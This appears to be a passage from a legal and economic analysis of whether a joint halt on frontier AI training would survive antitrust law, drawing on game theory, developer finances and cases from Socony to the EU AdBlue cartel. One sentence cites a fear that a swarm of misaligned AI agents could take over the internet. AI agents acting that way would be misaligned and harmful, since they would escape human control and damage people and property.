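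When a joint halt earns each developer only 1, two companies that cared only about profit would not sign. But suppose each developer that trains also harms each developer, itself included, by 1. If both train, each suffers a total harm of 2, which cancels its profit and leaves it with 0, so both now prefer a joint halt. Neither will stop alone, however, because training leaves a developer better off whether its rival trains (0 instead of −1) or stops (4 instead of 1).

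A joint halt beats a race only if the harm is greater than one half. If the harm were greater than 4, each developer would stop whatever its rival did, so they would not need an agreement. A company that says it is worried but will not stop alone may therefore be sincere, if it believes the harm is between one half and 4.

A halt for safety and a halt for profit look the same from outside. In both, each developer would most like to train alone, then to stop together, then to race, and would least like to stop alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma that commentators describe, and it fits a cartel as well as a safety agreement. In either case, an observer would see two companies insist that they cannot stop by themselves, sign an agreement, and ask for an auditor because each has a reason to cheat. According to Axios, Altman said the need to pace development was "in everyone's interest". Either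 pair of developers could truthfully say that a halt was in both their interests.

If a joint halt earned each developer 3 and training did the same harm, the developers would have reason to stop both for profit and to prevent the harm. There might then be no answer to which was the real reason.

The example also complicates the claim that a halt is for the benefit of outsiders, because the harm in the table falls on the developers. If training did enormous harm to the public but none to the developers, and they cared only about profit, they would still race. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on other people. It would affect a developer's decision only if the developer bore some of it, faced lawsuits or lost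 reputation, or had managers who cared about the victims. A more accurate distinction is that the benefit of a safety halt comes from avoiding harm, while a cartel's comes from customers.

### What the companies' accounts suggest

The developers have losses that a halt might reduce. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. Its revenue was only $10 billion. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion, but its net losses exaggerate its difficulties, because $94 billion of the $104 billion it lost in the first nine months of the year was an accounting charge related to its financing. Its operations still slipped back into loss in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third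 quarter*.

Both companies depend on investors to cover the gap. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put off going public until 2027 and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic is under less immediate pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written before the third-quarter accounts came out, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

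This trouble differs from that of the plant owners, who have too much capacity because customers have gone. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in a single quarter and Anthropic's by about 47%. Their combined revenue rose from roughly $18 billion to $27 billion, although the two companies count revenue differently. They could hardly have grown that much just by taking each other's customers. New models probably account for some of the growth, since The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links OpenAI's recovery partly to demand for its more recent models. The developers would therefore probably lose sales in a joint halt.

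But other evidence suggests that the developers compete for the same customers. OpenAI recovered with "aggressive price cuts" as well as new models, and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when rivals' models had improved relative to its own. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, stopping alone would badly hurt Anthropic's business. It is much weaker evidence that a joint halt would do so, because the rivals would not be pulling ahead.

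A halt would cut spending almost at once, but developers would lose sales only later, when the missing models would have gone on the market. A developer short of cash might welcome that delay, unless investors who had paid for rapid growth began to provide less money. Based on the public figures, a six-month halt seems more likely to reduce profits than to raise them, but not by enough to rule out a commercial motive.

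### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the companies want to protect their position. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration refused an exemption and dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The request also seemed like a ruse to Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

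Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals for a slower pace would all benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. When Amodei called for the slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition. This is close to the version of the example in which the developers have both safety and profit as reasons to stop.

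The companies answer that caution has cost them money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The legal publication Lawfare notes that he has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. That argument helps rebut the charge that the leaders want to keep newcomers out, but not the charge that they want an agreement to pause competition with one another.

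Anthropic's legal form also allows its directors to accept some loss of profit for the sake of safety, though this does not show that they would. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose.

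Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence. Its rivals had not agreed to stop, so the delay cannot have been a way to share in a cartel's profits. Either Anthropic feared the consequences of going ahead more than the developers in the example do, or the delay cost it little. Six weeks may well have cost little, and a company that would accept that loss alone might still profit if all the developers stopped for six months.

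### What would tell the two cases apart

The most useful document would be a forecast comparing a developer's profits under a joint halt with its profits if everyone kept training. Comparing the joint halt with stopping alone would not help, because stopping alone loses money in both versions of the example. If a board approved the halt expecting higher profits, commercial reasons would be enough to explain its decision. If it approved the halt even though it expected lower profits, that would be strong evidence of another motive.

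Companies can write documents for show, so budgets, chip orders and sales forecasts that staff prepared for other purposes deserve more weight. Public statements are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. A plaintiff would quote Amodei's September remark that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though that may mean only that nobody would fall behind by being careful.

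The terms of the halt could also help show whether the developers are worried about danger. If they are, one would expect evidence of danger to decide when the halt starts and ends, and a duty to use the time for safety work. A halt that lasted until revenue recovered, or that had the developers share information about prices and customers, would look much more like a cartel. The example halt has neither of those features, but it starts on a fixed date and does not require any safety work during its six months.

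The developers could go further and make the halt unprofitable by requiring each of them to fund independent safety research. Where a joint halt is profitable, it adds 1 to each developer's profit, so a required payment of more than 1 would remove the commercial reason for signing. Jointly promising lower prices instead would be legally risky because, under *Socony*, agreements to lower prices are unlawful, as are agreements to raise them. The payment would not help customers, who would still wait longer for better models.

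## Can the aim of protecting the public save an agreement under United States law?

If the four developers could prove that they expected to lose money on the halt and signed it only to prevent a catastrophe, they would answer the suspicion that they wanted relief from competition, but they probably still wouldn't win the case. Grain dealers, engineers, dentists, defence lawyers and universities have all told American courts that their agreements served the public. The Supreme Court has treated such aims as evidence of an agreement's likely effect on competition, but not as a reason to permit an agreement that harms it.

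*Socony* ruled out good purposes as a defence to price-fixing. But a halt on training doesn't set a price, so the developers would look to cases about other kinds of restraint.

### What purpose is evidence of

*Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) concerned a rule at the world's leading grain market. After each day's regular trading, members held a short session known as the Call, where they traded grain that was on its way to Chicago or soon would be. From 1906, a member who wanted to buy this grain overnight had to bid the Call's closing price. The government called this price-fixing. The exchange said it wanted to give members regular hours and break the hold of four or five warehouse owners on this part of the trade, but the trial judge struck out those explanations.

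The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brandeis wrote that a judge must ask whether a restraint merely regulates and perhaps promotes competition, or whether it may suppress competition. The restraint's history and the reason for it are relevant to that question. A good intention would not save a bad restraint, he wrote, but "knowledge of intent may help the court to interpret facts and to predict consequences".

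The Chicago rule might have been a way to pay farmers less, or a way to move business into an open session with more bidders. Knowing what problem the members were trying to solve helps a judge guess which it was. The Court then examined the rule's effects and decided for the exchange because the rule covered only a small part of the grain and part of the day, had no appreciable effect on general prices, and drew more trade into the public session.

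### Engineers, dentists, lawyers and college athletes

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a public safety defence. The society's code of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public.

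The trial judge never decided whether that was true, and the Supreme Court held that no finding was needed. It applied the rule of reason, which does not allow a defendant to argue that competition itself is unreasonable, and found the ban unlawful on its face. The Court called the safety argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also rejected the argument that engineers should get an exception because large projects often affect public safety.

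This ruling would hurt the developers even before they called a witness. A judge who followed *Professional Engineers* could exclude as irrelevant any evidence that racing is dangerous, even excellent evidence from the developers' own tests and from outside experts.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the justification was patients' health. Insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays so that they could refuse to pay for unnecessary treatment, and a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send them. The dentists argued that an X-ray alone is not enough for a proper diagnosis, so insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court again used the rule of reason and found a violation. It compared the argument to the engineers', because both groups claimed that customers with more freedom or information would make "unwise and even dangerous choices". It added that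 the dentists had not shown that any patient suffered. The dentists also argued that the insurers' reviews broke state law, but the Court answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice just because it may be unlawful.

The most sympathetic defendants were probably those in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. regularly represented people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court, rates unchanged since 1970. In September 1983 most of them stopped taking new cases. The courts could not cope, and within about two weeks the city raised the rate to $35 an hour for all work. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better defence for the poor.

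The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the increase had improved representation, as the lawyers claimed. It still applied the per se rule, because the lawyers were competitors who had withheld their services to raise the price, and their social justifications did not make that lawful. The Court compared per se rules to bans on speeding and on stunt flying over crowded areas, which apply even to drivers and pilots who hurt nobody. Three justices disagreed in part, mainly because the boycott was also a political protest.

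In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on what their universities could give them. A trial judge struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The National Collegiate Athletic Association asked the Supreme Court for more lenient treatment, partly because its members serve the social purpose of higher education. The justices unanimously refused, writing that the Court had regularly rejected requests for "special dispensation from the Sherman Act" for agreements that serve important social objectives, and that such requests should be made to Congress. *Alston* leaves less room for a public-safety defense than the older cases do, because the Court presented its refusals as a settled practice that covers every kind of defendant.

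### Why a halt might be different

All these defendants stood to gain if their agreements worked. The engineers could charge more if they didn't bid against each other, the dentists could avoid questions about their treatment by withholding X-rays, and the lawyers wanted higher pay. Developers who expected to lose money from a halt could argue that their position was different.

The Court drew a similar distinction in the lawyers' case. The lawyers had compared themselves to black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who boycotted white merchants in the 1960s to demand equal treatment. The Constitution protected that boycott, but the Court replied that the residents had sought no special advantage for themselves in the market. But the residents were also customers making a political protest, whereas developers are competing sellers whose promise not to train models is a business decision,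 even if they announce it with a political message.

A better argument for the halt is that competition discourages care when the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a business can choose between a hasty model for $20 and a careful one for $25, and the hasty one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage. If the business itself would suffer the damage, the hasty model costs it $30 on average, so it buys the careful one. If strangers would suffer the damage, the hasty model costs the business only $20, and the careful developer loses the sale. The business hasn't made a mistake in either case, and adding a fifth or sixth developer wouldn't change its choice. The strangers could sue afterwards, but they couldn't recover more than the developer has.

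On this view, the engineers and dentists lost because they wanted to protect customers who could protect themselves. People who buy nothing from an AI developer cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy, so competition cannot protect them. A court that considered the developers' safety argument would therefore not be second-guessing any customer's choice.

One appeals court has considered a social justification for an agreement among competitors. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit reviewed an agreement among the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to give financial aid only to students who needed it. The schools met every spring to compare how much they expected families to pay when more than one school had admitted the same student. If the figures differed by more than $500, they settled on a common one, so a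 gifted student could not use one school's offer to get a better one from another. MIT, the only school that went to trial, argued that the agreement saved money the schools would have spent competing for top students and left more for students who otherwise couldn't attend.

The trial judge condemned the agreement after a shortened analysis. The Third Circuit sent the case back for a full analysis that would take more account of the social benefits. It distinguished the cases of the engineers and dentists, who had assumed that customers choose badly when left alone. MIT claimed that the agreement gave poorer students choices they would not have in an unrestricted market. The parties settled before a second trial, so no court decided whether the benefits were enough. Congress later exempted some agreements of this kind but let the exemption lapse in 2022.

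Developers could borrow only part of MIT's argument. Like MIT, they could say that they don't think customers choose badly. But the poorer students were customers of the universities, and antitrust law already values wider choice for customers. A halt gives customers less choice, and the benefit goes to other people.

The contrast between customers and outsiders is also less sharp than it first seems:

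| Agreement | Whom the defendants said it helped | Who paid for the service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Professional Engineers* | Clients and the wider public | Clients | Unlawful under the rule of reason |
| *Indiana Federation of Dentists* | Patients | Patients and their insurers | Unlawful under the rule of reason |
| *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* | Poor defendants | The city | Unlawful per se |
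| *Brown University* | Poorer students | Students and their families | Sent back for a full analysis, then settled |
| Example halt | Anyone a catastrophe would reach | Subscribers and businesses | No ruling |

Two of the losing antitrust defendants had already claimed to protect people outside the transaction. The engineers claimed to protect drivers, who could be killed by an unsafe bridge without ever having hired an engineer. The lawyers claimed to protect poor people facing criminal charges in Washington. The city set and paid the lawyers' rates, and price competition among lawyers would not have improved their clients' defence. The halt differs mainly in the size of the harm it aims to prevent.

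### Does *Professional Engineers* leave room for catastrophe?

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. The risks are catastrophic and diffuse and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court "might treat monitored, evaluation-triggered pauses more charitably". He cites no case that supports this, and he thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

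Part of the opinion in *Professional Engineers* does depend on customers being able to protect themselves. The Court reasoned that competition improves every element of a bargain, including safety, because buyers can choose among rival offers. That reasoning holds for the business that would suffer the $10,000 of damage itself, but not for the one that would leave strangers to suffer it. Felstead's suggestion would be strong if the opinion had stopped there.

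But the US Supreme Court anticipated that competition would sometimes turn out badly, and wrote that even then "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". It also considered harm to strangers, listing cars, drugs, food and aircraft components among the products that can seriously harm individuals or the public at large if badly made. It concluded that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute. A judge could therefore have to reject the developers' argument about strangers even while agreeing with it.

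The scale of the danger is harder to dismiss. The justices were thinking of faulty cars and collapsing buildings, and Congress in 1890 presumably chose competition because it expected the public to benefit. It would be odd to read that choice as putting competition above the public's survival. Yet the opinion sets no level of danger above which judges may weigh the merits of competition, and the reason for leaving the matter to Congress gets stronger as the stakes rise. Four companies would be deciding how much risk the world should run, and for how long, on technical evidence that experts dispute. Most judges would probably decline to rule on whether the companies had chosen well unless the danger was close and obvious, and in that case the government could order a halt itself.

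The details of the opinions leave a little more room for a public-safety argument. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, did not join the part of the majority opinion that defines the rule of reason so narrowly. He wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever count for professions that regulate themselves, but he thought the engineers' ban was far too broad even if they could. The majority also noted that the ban covered simple as well as complicated projects, and experienced as well as naive clients. The majority let the society ask the trial court to approve a guideline aimed more closely at deceptively low bids.

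The example halt is too broad in the same way, because it starts on a fixed date. Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to a pause triggered by a failed test, but even if he is right, that would not cover this agreement. Redrafting the halt around a test would help only up to a point. The narrower purpose that the Court approved, stopping engineers from misleading clients about price, makes competition work better. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement not to advertise a model as safe until it had passed a stated test, which would not halt training.

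### Coal, climate and three asset managers

A pending lawsuit in Texas comes closer to the developers' position. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage investment funds that own shares in all nine publicly traded American coal producers. Eleven states led by Texas sued them in November 2024, and two more had joined by January, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states say the three firms agreed to use their shares to make the coal companies produce less.

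*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2025) sets out the allegations. The three managers together held about 25% to 34% of the shares in seven of the nine companies. They joined investor groups committed to cutting emissions, then voted against directors or pressed executives privately. Between 2019 and 2022, the companies' output fell by 18–19% in the affected markets and prices rose by 21–25%. Privately owned producers in one of those markets, the South Powder River Basin, increased their output.

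Climate change is a textbook externality, because a power station's emissions harm people who buy none of its electricity. If American courts were willing to weigh harm to outsiders against a loss of competition, a coal case would be a natural place to do it. The comparison with a training halt is imperfect, because the defendants own shares in coal producers and do not mine coal themselves. The states also complain about coal that customers wanted to buy at the time, whereas a halt would leave existing models on sale.

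In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and US Department of Justice supported the states in the *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025). They quoted the trial lawyers' case to support their position that a climate objective is no defence. They argued that cutting carbon would no more excuse the alleged conduct than it would excuse airlines that fixed prices and so reduced the number of flights. People who never fly would also benefit from fewer flights, so on this reasoning a benefit to outsiders is no defence either.

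The agencies also argued that an agreement can be anticompetitive even if total output rises, if output would have risen faster without it. Developers whose sales kept growing during a halt would have to answer this argument. A statement of interest does not bind a court, and this one was partly political. In a press release, the Federal Trade Commission quoted its chair, Andrew Ferguson, on "climate change scaremongering" and a mission to protect coal. A future administration might view climate agreements or AI safety more favorably, but it would face the same Supreme Court precedents.

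On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the states' federal antitrust claims go ahead. He considered the managers' moral beliefs when deciding whether they had agreed on anything. The states had no direct evidence of an agreement, and he wrote that joining a climate group was a promise to the public, not necessarily a promise by the three managers to one another. The states therefore needed "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Kernodle accepted three: the managers' shared moral motive to fight climate change, the profit they stood to make from higher coal prices, and an alleged agreement to make the coal companies disclose their production plans. He still called the question of whether the managers had agreed a close call.

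Their moral motives therefore counted against them. Kernodle added that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations", citing *Alston*. Evidence of motive matters less for the example halt, which the developers have signed, than for companies that have only spoken in public. If the heads of several AI companies announce on the same day that they share a fear and want to slow down, a plaintiff can cite that shared fear as evidence of an agreement.

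The ruling is weak authority on whether a social benefit can ever justify a restraint. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and his remark about moral motives is one sentence in a discussion of whether a conspiracy existed. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) notes that the court has not yet taken up what Kernodle called "weighty economics questions", including whether coal production would have fallen anyway. S&P Global (2025) reported that BlackRock denies causing the cuts or coordinating with the other two, and blames years of falling demand from power stations. BlackRock is therefore not arguing that protecting the climate justified cutting coal output.

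The case has since moved further from that question. In February 2026 Vanguard settled for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it will not urge companies to take particular steps to reduce carbon emissions, nor threaten to sell their shares to influence them, and it will not take part in organisations that require members to commit to climate goals. NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) notes that BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March they asked the judge to drop the claims based on electricity prices, and the states objected in April. By May, according to Law360's case timeline, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, the two companies were arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and a household's electricity bill. A ruling on that request would decide whose losses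 count, but it would not resolve whether a climate motive matters.

Vanguard's settlement set no precedent, but it shows that a company may give up a public-interest commitment before any court has ruled on it.

### What motive can do when a court chooses the category

A safety motive can help at characterization only if it changes what the judge expects the agreement to do. In *Brown University*, the Third Circuit declined to apply the per se rule partly because the universities claimed to have acted from altruism and not to raise revenue, which made the court less sure that the agreement was anticompetitive. In the trial lawyers' case, the Supreme Court assumed that the result was good for the poor but still applied the per se rule. Nobody doubted that the lawyers had agreed to withhold their services until the price went up.

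Developers would want a court to treat them like the universities. They could point out that no American court has ruled on a joint pause in AI training, and Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements with which they have little experience. The strength of this argument depends on whether a limit on training counts as a limit on output. If it plainly does, their motive won't matter, but if that is uncertain, evidence of why they signed might persuade a judge to make a fuller inquiry.

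The most useful evidence would again be a forecast of lower profits, because it bears on the halt's likely effect on the market. But it wouldn't settle the matter. A developer could expect both lower profits and higher prices if it lost more from the models it didn't train than it gained from slower price cuts. Customers would then be worse off even though the developer had made a real sacrifice. Universities are also more believable than AI companies when they say they aren't trying to make money.

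### What motive can do under the rule of reason

If the per se rule did not apply, a judge could still use the developers' motive as evidence, as Brandeis suggested, to interpret an ambiguous clause or predict how the parties would behave once the halt ended. But the judge could not weigh the motive as a benefit against the agreement's harm. After *Professional Engineers* and *Alston*, only benefits to competition clearly count, and a lower risk of catastrophe for third parties is not one.

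Good motives also help an agreement less than bad ones hurt it. The Federal Trade Commission and US Department of Justice cite cases in which courts said that either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect can be enough for civil liability, so developers could not offset messages showing a commercial motive with equally sincere ones about safety. Brandeis had earlier written that a good intention does not save an objectionable rule, "or the reverse", which suggests instead that a bad intention does not condemn a harmless one.

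Developers could try to describe safety as something customers pay for. The description mattered in *Alston*, where the justices gave no weight to the social value of higher education, but the courts did consider the claim that fans like college sport better when the players are amateurs, because a distinct product gives viewers more choice. A developer might likewise argue that banks and hospitals would buy more AI if they trusted it more, and that a pause would earn that trust.

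If customers valued caution, a developer that paused alone and advertised the fact would gain business without needing its rivals' agreement. The developers might reply that customers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. That is a good argument for shared tests and published results, which would inform customers without stopping anyone's training. *Alston* does not require companies to use the least restrictive means available, but a plaintiff can still win by showing that a substantially less restrictive one would work about as well.

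The developers might also argue that without a halt, a catastrophe would destroy the market and leave no competition to protect. But the exception for sports leagues would not help them, because companies already make and sell frontier models without such an agreement. A judge would be more likely to treat the developers' argument as a version of the oil companies' complaint in *Socony* that competition was ruining their industry.

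So the main advantage of reaching the rule of reason, which has little to do with safety, is that the plaintiff would have to prove that the halt caused substantial harm to competition. The developers could contest that with ordinary evidence about prices, quality and rivals. The Chicago grain exchange won this way, but its rule affected only a small part of its market for part of each day. Four developers with 90% of frontier revenue would find it harder to show that six months without a large training run had so little effect.

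## Does it matter that a halt stops training rather than sales?

When the owners of ten plants agree to close three, customers can buy less the following week. When the example halt begins, customers can still buy everything they could the day before, and each developer can still set its own prices. The halt affects only models that haven't been made yet. Its defenders can therefore argue that the developers have agreed only to postpone work on an input, not on a price or a quantity of anything they sell, and that courts have little experience with such agreements.

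Suppose the four largest publishers of medical textbooks agree not to commission new editions for six months. They keep printing the current editions and competing on price, and they may sell as many copies as before. But two years later, students will be learning from older books than they otherwise would have, and most will never know. Whether the publishers have cut output depends on whether output means copies or editions.

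The distinction between stopping training and stopping sales would do little to help the publishers under European law, because the treaty covers limits on technical development as well as production. It could decide the case in the United States, since the per se rule ordinarily covers agreements to limit output.

### Is a training run output?

The leading American case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the 1984 ruling on televised college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association limited how many games the networks could show and how often any one team could appear. Two universities with popular teams, Oklahoma and Georgia, wanted to sell the rights to more games. The Supreme Court called the plan a limitation on output because it left fewer broadcasting rights for sale.

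The Court compared the games sold under the plan with those colleges would have sold in a competitive market. That weakens the developers' first point. If the models available during a halt should likewise be compared with those customers would have had without it, the developers can't defend the halt by pointing out that customers can still buy the old models.

But the football plan limited what the colleges sold, whereas AI developers don't sell training runs. During the halt, the developers could move chips from training to serving customers, answer more questions than before and release several new models built from smaller runs. If output means the quantity sold, it might rise. A plaintiff would have to argue that output includes quality, or that the largest new models are a separate product whose supply has stopped. Both claims are reasonable, but a judge would need market evidence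 to assess either one, and the per se rule is meant to spare courts that work.

Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement would probably look like an output restriction, because the parties would agree to curtail "research, development, and supply of models". He was discussing the 2023 coordinated pausing scheme, in which developers also stop deploying models similar to the one that failed its test. The example halt does not restrict supply, so it looks less like an output restriction.

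Felstead applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and he thinks the resulting deal might unlawfully limit output.

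Even if a judge declined to apply the per se rule, the developers might not get a full hearing under the rule of reason. Courts sometimes take a shorter "quick look" at agreements whose harm would be obvious to someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics". The plaintiff then does not have to prove the harm in detail, and the defendants must offer a justification. The Court did much the same in *Board of Regents*, where it did not condemn the football plan automatically but still expected the association to justify a plain limit on price and output. The developers would prefer to rely on *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), in which the Court wanted a closer look at dentists' limits on advertising because those limits might have helped patients as well as harmed them.

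### How much is inexperience worth?

Felstead's point that courts may spare unfamiliar arrangements comes from *Board of Regents*, but the passage does little to help developers. The Court wrote that its decision rested on the special needs of a sports league rather than on judges' inexperience. In a footnote, it accepted that inexperience is a reason not to extend per se rules, but added that limits on price and output are usually suspect enough for judges to condemn them without studying the industry.

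*Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979) is a better precedent for the developers. Composers and music publishers licensed their songs through two organisations, ASCAP and BMI. Each sold a blanket licence, which let a broadcaster play anything in a catalogue of a million or more songs for a single fee. The television network CBS called this price-fixing, and literally it was, since thousands of competing composers sold at a common price. The Supreme Court still refused to apply the per se rule. It said that the label did not necessarily settle the question, and that courts should put a practice in the per se category only after considerable experience with it. The test was whether the practice would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". The appeals court later upheld the licence under the rule of reason.

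Developers could argue that "output limitation" is an easy label too, but the Court had a further reason for leniency that does not apply to them. No composer alone could have sold instant access to millions of songs, so the blanket licence was partly a new product. Composers also remained free to license their songs directly to broadcasters. A halt creates no product for customers to buy, and none of the four developers may start a large training run on its own.

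A plaintiff would answer *BMI* with *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). About 70% of the doctors in Maricopa County belonged to a foundation whose members voted on the maximum fees they would charge patients with approved insurance. The doctors argued that the maximums kept costs down and that judges had little experience applying antitrust law to health care. The Supreme Court still applied the per se rule, by four votes to three, relying on *Socony* to hold that the rule against price fixing was the same in every industry. It distinguished *BMI* because the doctors were selling the same medical services as before.

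The developers have to show that the *restraint* is new, not just that AI is. A plaintiff would describe the halt as an agreement among rivals to do less, a kind of restraint about as old as antitrust law. The developers would describe it as a limit on research that doesn't restrict any sales. *Maricopa* does not settle which description is right, because the doctors in that case had agreed on prices and the developers have not. A careful judge would probably hesitate to apply the per se rule, but might still apply only quick-look review. The developers would then need a justification, and safety is unlikely to count as one.

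### Macaroni and smog

American authorities have acted against agreements that left the finished product on sale, including a crisis cartel among buyers. Manufacturers make the best macaroni from durum, a hard wheat, and in 1961 the durum crop was poor. Members of the National Macaroni Manufacturers Association agreed to make their macaroni from half durum and half other wheat rather than bid against each other for the short supply. The Federal Trade Commission found that they had done this to hold down the price of durum. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that this was price-fixing and illegal per se.

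The macaroni case shows that an agreement about an input can fall under the per se rule even when it sets no price for the final product and customers can still buy it. Under *Socony*, the method used to fix a price is immaterial, so it made no difference that this agreement worked through a recipe.

But the macaroni makers lost because their recipe was a way to control the price of wheat. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement to train less in order to make chips or computing cheaper. The example halt does not limit how much computing anyone buys, so a chip supplier making this claim would need evidence that the developers expected prices to fall and wanted them to. A message about cheaper computing between the developers' finance departments would badly damage their defense.

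The closest American case about research never reached a judgment. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete in developing and installing devices to reduce air pollution from cars. They allegedly shared the relevant patents without charge and introduced new devices only on agreed dates. Under those terms, a carmaker that paid to develop a better device could neither install it before its rivals nor charge them for using it, so it had little reason to develop one.

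The carmakers settled the "smog" case that autumn through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. They admitted nothing but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution control. The decree sets no precedent because the judge approved the settlement without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. Private plaintiffs also cannot rely on such a decree alone to prove a violation if the parties agreed to it before any witness testified.

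The case shows that the Justice Department thought an agreement to hold back research could violate the Sherman Act even while cars remained on sale. But the settlement also helps the developers a little, because courts would have more of the experience that *BMI* requires if the carmakers had gone to trial and lost.

### The carmakers' small tanks

Article 101(1)(b) of the European treaty covers agreements that limit technical development or investment, and on any ordinary reading a ban on large training runs limits both. European authorities therefore don't need to show that a training run is output. The Irish beef case showed that they can also object to a cut in capacity even when the remaining plants can supply everyone.

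The closest European decision also concerns carmakers and pollution. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, and manufacturers can remove much of this pollution by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Up to a point, using more fluid makes the exhaust cleaner, but it also requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. If a 20-litre tank has to last 10,000 kilometres, the car can use two litres per 1,000 kilometres. To use three, the manufacturer would have to fit a 30-litre tank or ask drivers to refill after about 6,700 kilometres. Rivals that agree on both tank size and refill distance have therefore agreed, in effect, on how much fluid a car can use.

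Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the sizes of their cars' fluid tanks and the distance between refills, and exchanged information about how much fluid they expected cars to use. *Case AT.40178*, a letter to the companies from the European Commission's competition department (2021), dates the conduct from June 25, 2009 to October 1, 2014. According to the European Commission's (2021) summary of the case, the carmakers agreed on the first day to use small tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres.

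The law already set minimum standards for these emissions. The Commission objected because the companies had agreed not to compete to exceed them. DieselNet, a publication on diesel technology, quotes the Commission's finding that the companies had removed uncertainty about one another's plans for cleaning "beyond and above the legal requirements". The companies replied that they had organised their meetings to avoid competition issues. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* reports the Commission's answer that carmakers used environmental performance in their advertising and that their own documents showed they thought customers cared about refills.

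The Commission fined the companies €875 million in July 2021. Volkswagen's share was €502 million and BMW's was the rest. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Hornkohl and Jorna (2021) explain in *Uncharted legal territory?* that this was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development. The Commission found a restriction by object, so the companies could not defend themselves by saying that they had never carried out the agreement. BMW complained that the Commission was in uncharted territory. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was new, so a second group of companies could hardly expect the same reduction.

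All three groups settled, so the Commission did not have to defend its reasoning against a full challenge from them. It also dropped a parallel charge about filters for petrol cars because the evidence was too weak. Even so, the case is uncomfortably close to a training halt by AI developers. Competitors kept selling their existing products and set their own prices, but they received very large fines for agreeing to hold back one line of technical development.

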